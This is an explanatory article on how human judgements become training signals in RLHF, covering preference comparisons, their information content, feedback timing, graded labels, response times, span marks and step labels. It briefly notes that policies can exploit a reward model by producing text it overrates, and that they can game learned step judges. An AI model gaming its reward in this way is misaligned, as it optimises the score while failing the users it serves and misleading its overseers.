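# Bandwidth and Timing of Human Feedback in RLHF for Language Models

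## How human judgements become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. Before this stage, the model has learned to predict the next word in text from the internet, but a likely continuation of a question may not be a good answer to it. Nobody has a formula for a good answer, but people can recognise one when they read it. Developers therefore collect people's judgements, train a second model to predict them, and then train the language model to produce replies that the second model scores highly.

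Human judgements usually take the form of preference comparisons, in which a person reads two finished replies to the same prompt and says which is better. This conveys rather little about what the person wanted. The person also makes the judgement after reading the replies but before anyone has acted on them. Engineers chose this arrangement for practical reasons and could have chosen others.

### From a choice to a changed model

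Suppose a user writes that she has four days in Lisbon with her mother, who has trouble with stairs, and asks where they should stay. The language model produces two replies. Reply A suggests a plain hotel on flat ground near the river. Reply B is better written and suggests a guesthouse with a fine view in the old town. Someone reads both and picks A.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard account of what happens next, based on OpenAI's work on InstructGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate these using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked sampled replies to 33,000 prompts, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs. They used these pairs to train a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a reply and returns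 a single number. In the last step, the policy (the language model being trained) answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) made high-scoring answers more probable.

Without a constraint, the last step tends to go wrong because the policy can find text that the reward model overrates. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty that grows as the policy's word probabilities move away from those of the model it started from. The score covers the whole reply and does not show that the sentence about the flat street decided the judgement. The algorithm has to work out which part of a reply earned the judgement, a problem known as credit assignment.

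The step from choices to numbers rests on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Say the reward model gives reply A a score of 1.8 and reply B a score of 0.6. The difference is 1.2, and sigmoid(1.2) is about 0.77, so the model predicts that a person will choose A roughly 77 times in 100. Training minimises a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the person picks A, the loss is 0.26 and the scores move a little further apart. If the person picks B, the loss is 1.46 and the scores move closer together by a larger amount.

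The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose the zero point themselves, and they set it so that the example answers written by their contractors averaged zero. Because only differences count, a comparison does not establish that the winning reply is good. Nathan Lambert points out in the *Preference Data* chapter of his RLHF textbook that a model can still learn from a choice between two wrong replies.

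In a test that split the contractors into groups, InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by contractors whose labels they had trained on and 69.6% of choices by the others. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so a reward model predicted one contractor's choice about as well as another contractor would have. This accuracy was enough for tuning to have a large effect, with contractors preferring the largest InstructGPT model's replies to those of the untuned GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of cases.

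A later method, direct preference optimization (DPO), drops the separate reward model. A reply's score is instead a constant times the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model. Training adjusts the policy until the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to these scores, fits the same recorded pairs.

### Bandwidth, and the moment of asking

Bandwidth here means how much usable information about what a person wants a feedback channel carries, per judgement or per minute of the person's time. A choice between two replies carries at most one bit. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a post on an earlier experiment with a simulated robot, counts each choice as one bit and reports that the robot learned a backflip from "900 bits of feedback".

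A labeller's choice between two responses carries at most one bit, and disagreement among labellers lowers that limit. If every pair had a right answer and each labeller missed it independently at the same rate, agreement of 72.6% would imply that each is wrong about 16% of the time. A choice that unreliable carries only about 0.36 of a bit. This estimate counts honest differences of taste as errors and treats all pairs as equally hard, so it is crude, but it gives the order of magnitude. The Lisbon user would have conveyed far more in five seconds by writing "my mother can't do the stairs".

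Feedback timing is the moment when someone records a judgement or reaction, and the Lisbon conversation has four such moments. The first is while the reply is still appearing. If the model recommends the guesthouse, the user may reach the words "a short climb from the tram stop", frown, and perhaps stop the reply. Her reaction is brief and ambiguous, but it is tied to a particular place in the text. The second is just after the reply, when she can press thumbs-up or thumbs-down or choose between two versions. She may well press thumbs-up, because the guesthouse sounds charming and she has forgotten the climb.

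The third opportunity for feedback comes after the session. By then she has exchanged a dozen messages about trams and restaurants, the model has replaced the guesthouse with something more sensible, and a single rating of four out of five covers the whole conversation. The fourth comes when she is home again and knows whether her mother got up to the room. Only this last judgement reflects whether the advice served its purpose, but she makes it long after reading the words that caused the trouble. In general, people who give feedback later know more about the outcome but remember less of the text.

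Existing interfaces mostly record the second moment. Lambert describes an early Anthropic tool in which a labeller holds a conversation, picks between two candidate replies and can also rate the conversation overall. Other examples are the paired answers that ChatGPT has shown to ordinary users and the thumbs up and down in public demonstrations. In a conversation of several turns, developers normally collect a preference only on the last turn. When they ask at every turn, the conversation usually continues from the chosen reply.

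InstructGPT's contractors read prompts that other people had written and tried to infer what those people wanted. Ouyang and colleagues concede that these inferences could be wrong. For a time, the researchers also asked the contractors whether a reply was "potentially harmful", but they dropped the question because answering it required too much speculation about how somebody would eventually use the text.

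### Live reward before language models

Earlier researchers had tried to collect feedback while an agent was acting. Cobot was a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community, whose members could reward or punish it as it interacted with them. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues report in *Cobot* that 254 users gave 3,171 rewards and punishments over five months of training, or about a dozen per user and twenty a day in total.

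TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) required closer attention from the trainer. In Knox and Stone's *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), a trainer watched a program play a simple game and pressed one key for approval and another for disapproval. The program fitted a model of the trainer's reward and at each step took the action with the highest predicted reward. It learned immediately from every key press but did not learn from silence, because a silent trainer might be content or might have stopped watching.

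Nine people trained the program to play Tetris, and by the third game it cleared about 66 lines on average, while other published methods cleared five or fewer at that stage. The best automatic methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games, so the human signal sped up early learning but did not lead to a high final standard of play.

Tetris suited the method because the program made less than one move a second, so a key press clearly referred to the move just made. In the other test, a simulated car had to rock its way out of a valley and took an action every 150 milliseconds, faster than anyone can react. Knox and Stone dealt with the delay by spreading the credit for each key press over the actions taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) puts the usual lag at 0.2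 to 0.8 seconds. The robot in that study made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it made between six and 24 more decisions before the trainer's feedback on the first one arrived.

MacGlashan and colleagues also found a less tractable problem, which is that people judge an action against the learner's earlier behaviour. They asked people recruited online to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain cells, and to rate each step from −50 to 50. In the last round, every dog took the same mediocre route. People gave its first step an average of +9.8 if the dog had behaved badly in earlier rounds, −18.3 if it had already been mediocre, and −10.8 if it had been good. A live reward therefore reflects the trainer's expectations as much as the action. To address this, they developed COACH, a learning algorithm that treats feedback as a judgement of how much an action improves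 on the learner's current behaviour.

### Short clips instead of a watching trainer

RLHF for language models descends from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots. Such agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and having a person watch and reward all of it would cost far too much. Three processes therefore ran in parallel, without waiting for one another. The agent practised, collecting rewards from a learned predictor. The system cut pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from that practice and sent them to a person to compare. It also refitted the predictor to all the comparisons so far using the Bradley–Terry formula, allowing for a 10% chance that the person had answered at random.

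Besides saving human time, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" gives consistency as a reason for using comparisons, since people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to give consistent absolute scores. The paper does not mention slow reactions as a reason. However, comparisons also avoid the problem of reaction delay that TAMER and COACH had to model, because each judgement belongs to a particular pair of clips however long the person takes.

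Across these tasks, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. Contractors took three to five seconds over an average comparison, and the experiments with real people each needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time (the paper's introduction puts the lower end at fifteen minutes). With 700 comparisons, the robots nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Atari took 5,500 comparisons, and its results were more mixed. On one game, Qbert, the agent never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. The backflip took 900 comparisons and under an hour, though the researchers did the judging themselves.

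Clip length also affected the bandwidth of human feedback. Longer clips gave the predictor more information per comparison but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what they were looking at. Christiano and colleagues looked for the shortest clip length at which judging time began to increase in step with length.

Work on live reward continued the same year with *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich et al., 2017), which extended the older method to richer visual settings. But RLHF for language models inherited the asynchronous design, in which the agent does not stop to wait for feedback and the person does not have to be there the whole time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) makes asynchronous feedback one of the criteria for the work it covers.

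### Judging in one week, training in another

For language models, the gap between a person's judgement and the model's learning from it has grown from minutes to weeks. When a labeller picks reply A in the middle of a conversation, her choice may decide which reply stays in the conversation, but it does not change the weights of the model that answers her next message. The choice goes into a dataset and can affect only a later version of the model.

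Lambert describes a typical contract for preference data, worth about $500,000, in which the vendor delivers weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer expects to throw away a good part of the early batches while both sides settle the instructions, and hopes to see the model improve by week four or five, though much of the learning comes after the last delivery.

This separation has a drawback, because the policy changes as it trains and old comparisons describe replies that it no longer writes. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long, repetitive rallies. Lambert accordingly advises collecting preferences on output from the current family of models. In a lecture, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, he also notes that people's preferences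 drift during and after labelling and depend on how someone frames the question, which is awkward for a procedure that stores a label and trains on it repeatedly.

The delay also lets a team inspect a batch and discard it before it affects the model, whereas TAMER acted on every key press at once. And because of the delay, there is no technical need to ask for the judgement immediately. If training starts in six weeks, the Lisbon user's verdict after her trip could still arrive in time.

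## Choosing between comparisons, rankings and ratings

No matter when people are asked for feedback, a designer has to decide what kinds of answers they can give. Someone reading the Lisbon replies could choose the better of two, rank several, rate each out of seven, or say how much better one is than another. Each format limits how much information an answer can carry, and human error and disagreement keep actual answers well below that limit.

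### The most a verdict can convey

The most information a labeller's judgment can give, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers, so a choice between two replies gives at most one bit. A full ranking of K replies has K! possible orders. Four replies have 24 orders, for a maximum of 4.6 bits, and nine have 362,880, for a maximum of 18.5 bits. A judgment reaches its maximum only if every answer was equally likely beforehand and the labeller makes no mistakes.

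| Form of verdict | Replies to read | Most bits | Most bits per reply read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two | 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Choice between two, tie allowed | 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Five grades of preference | 2 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Full ranking of four | 4 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| Full ranking of nine | 9 | 18.5 | 2.1 |
| Mark from 1 to 7 | 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

If reading takes most of a labeller's time, the last column matters most, and the 1-to-7 rating does best there. But the calculation counts the difference between a 5 and a 6 even if the same labeller would not make that distinction again the next day.

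The ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, but these carry fewer than 36 bits because they are not independent. If a labeller puts A above B and B above C, she has already put A above C. Thirty-six independent choices could come out in about 69 billion ways, of which only 362,880 correspond to an order, so each pair is worth about half a bit on average.

To collect comparisons faster for InstructGPT's reward model, Ouyang and colleagues showed each labeller between four and nine replies to a prompt. The labeller rated each reply from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice, and then ranked the replies. Only the ranking entered the reward model's loss. Pairs from the same ranking are not independent, because they share replies. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the model overfitted in a single pass, since each reply in a ranking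 of K could appear in K − 1 separate updates, or eight for a ranking of nine. They then put all the pairs from one prompt in a single training step and divided the loss by the number of pairs. This stopped the overfitting and improved accuracy on validation data. It also saved computation, since the model processed each of nine replies once instead of handling 36 pairs separately.

### What noise costs

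The estimate of 0.36 of a bit for an InstructGPT comparison starts from the agreement rate. If each labeller misses the right answer with probability e, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.726,

which gives e ≈ 0.16. The information left in one choice is then

1 + e·log2(e) + (1 − e)·log2(1 − e) ≈ 0.36 bits.

So about three such comparisons convey as much information as one error-free choice. This number depends heavily on how often labellers agree. OpenAI also hired a second group of labellers, who took no screening test and supplied no training data. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, which implies an error rate of 13% and 0.44 bits per comparison. At 60% agreement, each comparison would convey only 0.15 bits.

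The calculation assumes that labellers' errors are independent, that all pairs are equally hard, and that either reply is equally likely to be the right one. Errors are not independent if, for example, most labellers are biased towards long replies, because they will then choose the same wrong answer. Some pairs are also much easier than others.

At the opposite extreme, everyone sees the right answer on 45% of pairs and chooses at random on the rest. Agreement again comes to 72.6%. The average comparison carries 0.45 bits, all from the easy pairs, if the developers know which pairs were easy, but only 0.15 bits if they don't. Knowing how hard each choice was would triple the information in the same set of answers, which is a good reason to collect some measure of preference strength along with each choice.

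Agreement also varies with the task. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following, collected four judgements on each pair of replies from a pool of 16 annotators who had passed a qualification test. Agreement ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across eleven kinds of task and averaged 67.0%. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), agreement was 62.7%, but those annotators could also answer "equal", and people agree less often by chance when they have three options. The HREF figure compares each annotator with the others who judged the same item, so neither number can go straight into the formula above.

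Some disagreement between labellers reflects different preferences rather than error. A labeller with a bad knee may prefer the flat hotel, while a keen photographer may prefer the guesthouse with the view. Both have reported their preferences correctly, but the calculation counts one of them as wrong. If 70% of users would choose the hotel, a 70–30 split in the labels describes those users accurately, and collecting more labels will not remove it. A reward model without information about the user can only learn the proportion.

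Instructions can change a verdict too. OpenAI told labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user when it collected InstructGPT's training labels, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A labeller who followed both sets of instructions correctly could have reversed her verdict on the same pair.

### What a comparison leaves out

When a labeller picks reply A over reply B, her choice doesn't show whether A was much better or barely better, or whether either reply was suitable. If the form has no option for a tie, she has to break one arbitrarily. Her choice also doesn't show her reason or which sentence decided her, though she could have identified the sentence by marking a passage.

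Labellers who compare or rank replies do not need to share a rating scale. One labeller's 5 may be another's 6, and the same person may rate more harshly at the end of a long day. But if a labeller takes a point off every rating, the order of the replies stays the same.

People do not always agree more on relative judgements than on absolute ones. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of openly available instruction data, two annotators judged each of 119 examples both ways. Their agreement was 0.84 on whether a reply was acceptable and 0.72 on which of two replies was better, counting half a point when only one of them called a tie. Part of that gap may reflect a high acceptance rate, since two people who each accepted nine replies in ten at random would agree 82% of the time.

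An acceptability judgement also supplies something that no number of comparisons can. Adding ten to every score changes no Bradley–Terry prediction, and the same holds if the added amount, c(x), differs from one prompt x to the next. With r(x, y) as the score of reply y to prompt x,

[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B),

so the two Lisbon replies could score 1.8 and 0.6, or 11.8 and 10.6, while the replies to a question about tax stay where they were, because nobody ever compares a hotel recommendation with tax advice. The zero point that InstructGPT's developers chose fixes one number for the whole model and leaves the constants for individual prompts open. In practice the network settles on some value for each prompt, since it uses the same weights for all of them, but the labels do not determine that value.

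This is mostly harmless for training the policy, because the policy has to choose among replies to the same prompt, and adding a constant to all their scores does not change which is best. It matters to anyone who uses the score as a grade, for example to find the prompts on which a model does badly or to hold back replies below some threshold. Those uses require some form of absolute judgement.

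### Grades of preference and ties

The simplest way to recover strength is to ask for it. Meta's Llama team had labellers grade each preference as significantly, clearly, slightly or marginally better. When it trained Llama 3, however, it merged the top two grades and discarded the rest, according to Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. They propose keeping all the grades by turning each one into a number Z between 0 and 1, which stands for the share of people who would prefer the first reply. A tie becomes 0.5, and "slightly better" might become 0.75. The loss is the usual one with this fraction in place of a yes or no:

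−Z·log σ(d) − (1 − Z)·log σ(−d), where d is the difference between the two scores and σ is the sigmoid.

In the Lisbon example d was 1.2, and the reward model gave reply A a 77% chance of winning. A plain verdict for A (Z = 1) pushes the scores further apart. "Slightly better" (Z = 0.75) leaves them almost where they are, and a tie pulls them together. Liu and colleagues prove that, if graded labels match the population's preferences on average, they leave the expected loss unchanged and reduce the random noise the model has to fit. They reject an older statistical model that gives ties their own probability, because it needs an extra parameter and because predictions of ties aren't useful for a policy.

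Their experiments used no human labels. A reward model with 27 billion parameters supplied a preference probability for each pair, and the researchers drew labels with two, three or five levels from it. They then trained two small reward models on these labels and tested them on RewardBench, a public set of preference pairs that differ from the training data. With Llama 3.2 1B, accuracy rose from 76.7% for two levels to 80.2% for three and 81.0% for five. With Gemma 2 2B, it rose from 82.4% for two levels to 85.8% for three, and five levels brought no further gain. Most of the improvement thus came from adding the third level, which allows a tie. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, accuracy hardly changed for either model.

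These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers drew the labels so that they matched the judge's probabilities on average, so the assumption behind the theorem held by construction. Real labellers would need to know what share of people "slightly better" stands for, which is not obvious. Liu and colleagues suggest 75% in their proposed guidelines but use 80% in the experiment, and the lay summary of the conference version of *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* gives 60% as its example.

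A second experiment held the training set at 32,768 pairs and varied the proportion of ties. Liu and colleagues conclude that some ties help, but accuracy on RewardBench varied with no clear pattern. For Llama it was 76.6% with no ties, 75.5% with half and 77.5% with three-quarters. For Gemma it peaked at 84.9% with a quarter and fell to 82.4% with three-quarters. Ties more clearly reduced overconfidence. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, Llama's loss against the judge's own probabilities dropped from 1.04 to 0.33, and Gemma's from 6.48 to 0.60. When every pair was a tie, both models failed, since giving every reply the same score fits such data perfectly.

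### Timing the decision

A developer can also estimate strength without asking another question, because people usually take longer over close choices. Psychologists describe this with the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches one of two boundaries and the person decides. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) writes the state of the evidence at time t as

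S(t) = d·t + B(t),

where d is again the difference between the scores and B(t) is random motion. The person chooses one reply when S reaches ½ and the other when it reaches −½. With these boundaries, the probability of choosing the first reply works out at σ(d), exactly as in Bradley–Terry. The model also predicts decision times. Since the random motion averages out to zero, the average finishing point equals d times the average time, so dividing one by the other gives d directly.

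Decision time helps most when preferences are strong. Differences of 4 and 6 lead people to choose the better reply 98.2% and 99.8% of the time, so telling them apart from choices alone would take a great many labels. But the predicted decision time is almost a third shorter for a difference of 6 than for a difference of 4. Decision time helps much less when preferences are weak, since a difference of 1.2 shortens the decision by only about a tenth compared with two equally preferred replies.

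*In-Context Reward Adaptation* applies this to a reward model that adapts to a new person from a few of their choices, without retraining. It proves that choices alone cannot support such adaptation for every possible person, and then shows that adding decision times removes this obstacle. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) extends the approach to neural reward models and to pairs collected in the ordinary way. Its loss is designed so that small errors in estimating the timing model do not bias the learned reward. *ResponseRank* (2025) also treats time as a sign of preference strength, and notes that people read each other's hesitation in the same way, for example when bargaining.

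Response times can also help distinguish error from honest disagreement. Suppose seven users in ten prefer reply A by one point and the other three prefer reply B by four. Under Bradley–Terry, A wins 52% of comparisons, although the average preference favours B by half a point. Labels alone cannot distinguish this group from one in which everybody is nearly indifferent, but in the divided group the supporters of B would decide quickly. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) gives an estimator that recovers the average preference from anonymous labellers, provided they all share the same decision boundary. A labeller who is more cautious than the others violates this condition, and her slowness can be mistaken for indifference. Even a correct average does not settle whether a strong preference should count for more than a mild one.

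For replies of several paragraphs, a larger problem is that labellers spend much of the measured time reading, and interruptions may add to it. According to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, standard preference datasets for language models do not record response times, though recording them would take little work. A screenshot of InstructGPT's labelling page shows a running clock, but the loss used only the rankings.

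*Comparing Comparisons* describes a way to gauge how difficult a comparison is without timing the response. A person sees two pairs, indicates which is easier to compare, and then gives a preference on that pair. The first answer shows which preference is stronger. The method was designed for judging the behaviour of agents over time, where the person has to watch four clips. With text, they would have to read four replies.

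### When another kind of answer is worth more

A labeller could also write the answer she wanted, or correct a bad one. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all such responses as choices from a set of options, some of them never shown to the person. Under their model, a person chooses option c with probability

P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′)),

where the sum runs over everything she could have chosen and β measures how reliably she picks the best. With two options and β = 1 this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Someone who writes an example answer has chosen it from all the answers she might have written, so its ceiling is far above that of any ranking. Someone who switches a robot off has preferred stopping to whatever it was about to do.

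Because every response now fits the same formula, a system can estimate how much it would learn from each kind of question. This expected information gain is the average of log2[P(answer | wish) / P(answer)] over the possible wishes and answers. If the Lisbon user is equally likely to want step-free access or a view, and would choose accordingly nine times in ten, a choice between the flat hotel and the guesthouse yields an expected 0.53 bits. A choice between two equally scenic guesthouses on the same hill yields none, although it also has a maximum of one bit. The choice of pair can thus matter as much as the type of feedback. Jeon and colleagues add that a designer can include the person's time in the calculation.

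A simplified version was tested in eight small grid worlds, with 50 simulated sets of preferences and simulated people who never made mistakes. Demonstrations were the best feedback to request early on, when the system knew little, and comparisons became better later for settling the details. InstructGPT's developers followed the same order, collecting written demonstrations first and rankings afterwards.

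That order depends on how well people demonstrate. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, varied β in similar grid worlds. When they made the simulated people very unreliable, comparisons became more informative than demonstrations, even with the same β for both. An erratic demonstrator picks almost at random from a huge set of options, most of which reveal little, whereas the system can choose a revealing pair for a comparison. Overestimating people's reliability did more harm than underestimating it, because the system then treated their mistakes as strong evidence of what they wanted. In a study of seven people, with deliberately awkward controls for demonstrations, estimating each person's reliability from practice tasks led to better inferences, especially when the system chose which kind of feedback to request. In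 the practice tasks, both the person and the system were given the goal, which seems harder to arrange for something like the tone of an email.

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test on ten simulated control tasks, such as running and driving. They used the true reward or expert agents to generate six kinds of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (a value for a whole cluster of similar situations) and preferences between such descriptions. Across the tasks, other kinds matched or beat comparisons. The two descriptive kinds generally did best and held up well when the researchers added noise, but Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback would be difficult to collect from people.

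The study's design avoided some problems with both ratings and comparisons. A program assigned the ratings by dividing the range of returns into ten equal bands, so all ratings used the same scale and the standards did not drift. The study also left out comparisons between nearly equal clips, which people find hardest. It therefore gives good reason to doubt that comparisons are always best, but it does not establish what should replace them for language models.

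### The labels and the policy's reward

A reward model's scores add no human feedback to the labels it was trained on, however many of the policy's replies it scores. If each of InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings had covered nine replies and nobody had ever made a mistake, the rankings would have held about 610,000 bits, or 76 kilobytes. During reinforcement learning, the policy then received scores for 256,000 replies. Each score has several digits, but the network produces them by extrapolating from the labels, using what it learned from text before it was trained on them. This earlier training helps explain why so few bits can have such a large effect, since it had already taught the network something about why stairs matter to an elderly traveller.

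A more accurate reward model does not guarantee a better policy. Metz and colleagues found only a weak relation between how closely a learned reward matched the true one and how well the resulting agent performed. Agents came close to expert performance on a simulated humanoid task with a poorly matched reward, while a well-matched reward produced a mediocre agent on a task with a four-legged "ant". Liu and colleagues tested their graded labels only on reward models, so we don't yet know whether the gain of three or four points on RewardBench would lead to better replies for users.

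## Collecting marks, critiques and edits

People who compare, rank or rate replies judge each reply as a whole. Someone who spots a mistake usually also knows where it is and what is wrong with it, and can convey this by marking the passage, writing a critique or correcting the text. This detail helps developers only if the training step is designed to use it, and few people provide it outside paid labelling.

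### One false sentence in ten

Suppose the Lisbon user gets a ten-sentence reply recommending the flat hotel near the river. The seventh sentence wrongly says that the hotel has a lift, and the other nine are true. Pressing thumbs-down would show the developers that something was wrong, and highlighting the seventh sentence would also show them where. If they already knew that exactly one sentence was false but had no idea which, the highlight would give them log2(10), or about 3.3, bits of information.

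A written critique, such as "There's no lift, and my mother can't manage stairs", adds an explanation of what is false and why it matters to her. She could also correct the sentence herself to say that the hotel has no lift but has two rooms on the ground floor. Her edit gives the developers the correct wording for that part of the reply, but not her reason for wanting it.

These responses also change how training assigns credit. In PPO, a second network called the value model estimates, before each token (a word or part of a word), how much reward is still to come. If the reward turns out lower than this estimate, the algorithm makes the preceding tokens less probable, and the nearest ones take most of the blame. The adjustment for token t, known as its advantage, is

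A(t) = δ(t) + γλ·δ(t+1) + (γλ)²·δ(t+2) + …, where δ(t) = r(t) + γ·V(t+1) − V(t).

Here r(t) is the reward at token t, V(t) is the value model's estimate just before that token, and γ and λ are settings between 0 and 1.

With a single verdict, r(t) is zero until the last token, where the score for the whole reply arrives. Suppose each sentence has 20 tokens, γλ is 0.95 and the value model's estimate has not dropped during the reply. A low score then counts fully against the last token of sentence ten, but only about 5% as much (0.95^60) against the last token of sentence seven, 60 tokens earlier. Over many replies, the value model can learn to lower its estimate as soon as a false claim appears, which shifts the blame to that claim, but it has only whole-reply scores to learn from.

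A reward model trained on people's marks can place the penalty on the last token of sentence seven. The penalty then counts in full against that token, at 36% against the last token of sentence six, and not at all against sentences eight to ten.

Corrections narrow down the credit by comparison with the original reply. Developers can train on the two versions with DPO, which scores each reply by summing over its tokens. The first six sentences are the same in both versions, so they cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other. Training acts on the corrected seventh sentence and, usually much less, on the last three, which have the same words but follow different text. A critique can't be used in either calculation until someone turns it into a score or a new reply.

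### Separate reward models for separate faults

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) built a training process, Fine-Grained RLHF, around marked parts of a reply. A small language model answered ambiguous factual questions using passages supplied with them. Workers marked any text that was irrelevant, repetitive, incoherent, false or unsupported by the passages. They also noted information missing from the reply as a whole.

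When two workers marked the same 300 replies, they rarely agreed on an error's exact start and end, but they agreed reasonably well on which sentence contained it. The researchers therefore converted factual marks into labels on whole sentences, and irrelevance marks into labels on the stretches between commas or semicolons. They trained a reward model for each kind of fault. The relevance and factuality models gave +1 to a clean segment and −1 to a faulty one, while the completeness model gave one score at the end. Factuality had a weight of 0.5, so a true sentence gained half a point and a false one lost half a point.

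The marks cost no more per question than comparisons. Workers spent about six minutes on each question in either task and earned $1.65. In the comparison task, they judged six pairs made from four replies, so marking one reply took as long as comparing four. Writing a full answer took about 15 minutes.

In an evaluation on 200 questions, the model trained on marks made fewer factual errors than one trained on preferences. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of cases, less complete in 9.5%, and tied in the rest. The workers preferred its answers overall in 30.5% of cases (61) and the other model's in 24.5% (49). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time.

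The reward model trained on comparisons was also weak, predicting only 57.2% of workers' choices, against about 70% for InstructGPT's. Both methods used feedback on only 2,800 questions. The study therefore suggests that marks work better than comparisons when data is scarce, but this may not hold for a developer with hundreds of thousands of comparisons.

Another experiment by Wu and colleagues isolates the effect of giving rewards earlier. They trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using an existing toxicity classifier as the reward model. In one version, the policy received a single reward of 1 − P(y), where P(y) is the classifier's toxicity score for the whole output. In the other, it received a reward after each sentence, equal to the toxicity score before that sentence minus the score after it. These rewards add up to the starting score minus P(y), so the two versions' totals differ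 only by a constant. Yet toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.081 with sentence rewards and only to 0.130 with a single reward. The sentence rewards required more classifier runs but no further human judgements, so the gain seems to come entirely from better credit assignment.

With separate reward models, developers must also decide how much each fault matters. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight on relevance from 0.3 to 0.4, answers became less factual and about a quarter shorter. When they removed the relevance model, answers became about three-quarters longer, mostly because the policy copied text from the passages. By choosing the weights, developers make a trade-off for everyone that each labeller would make herself when comparing two replies.

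### Labels on steps of reasoning

Process supervision applies the same idea to the steps of a worked solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) asked people to label each step of a model's solution to a maths problem as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. This took about as much work as judging the whole solution, because a labeller without an answer key has to look for the first mistake anyway. The dataset still contained 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

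To make the labels more useful, the researchers picked solutions that their current reward model rated highly but that reached a wrong answer. The model must have misjudged at least one step in each of these. In a simulation, one label on a solution picked this way was as useful as about 2.6 labels on solutions picked at random.

The resulting reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score a solution. Ten steps at 0.95 give a score of 0.60, but lowering one of them to 0.1 reduces the score to 0.06. Lightman and colleagues used the scores to choose among up to 1,860 solutions per problem, and the chosen solution was right for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, choosing by these scores gave the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on whether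 final answers were right and 61.3% for picking the most common answer.

These reward models were trained on different solutions, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The researchers repeated it on a smaller scale with identical solutions, and step labels gave better results at every dataset size. But their large reward model supplied the labels in this test, because human labels would have cost too much. They also never used the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. In an earlier study of grade-school maths, Uesato and colleagues had found that the two kinds of supervision led to similar final performance.

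Later work has mostly tried to do without human step labels. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) sorts step labels into human, automated and hybrid, and describes the choice as a trade-off between fidelity and scale. In Math-Shepherd's automated method, a model continues a solution several times from a given step, and the step's label depends on how often these continuations reach the known answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out that such labels depend heavily on the model that writes the continuations. They also overrate a wrong step if the model later corrects the mistake.

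*ScalePRM* (2025) removes the need for known answers by having a model check each step several times and combining its verdicts. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), automatic labels can still be less reliable than judgements by people or language models. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues against using any learned model to judge steps, since a policy can learn to exploit it, and proposes checking steps with ordinary programs instead. These approaches suit mathematics and code much better than travel advice, where a false claim about a lift, for example, doesn't result from a faulty step that a checker could find by reading the reply.

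### Reasons attached to a choice

A labeller can also give a reason for an ordinary comparison. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* tests this on imaginary mushrooms with six features, such as colour, shape and weight. People choose the better of two mushrooms, say which they prefer on each feature, and describe in words which features mattered. The training loss combines both sets of answers:

loss = (1 − β)·(loss on whole mushrooms) + β·(loss on features), with β = 0.5.

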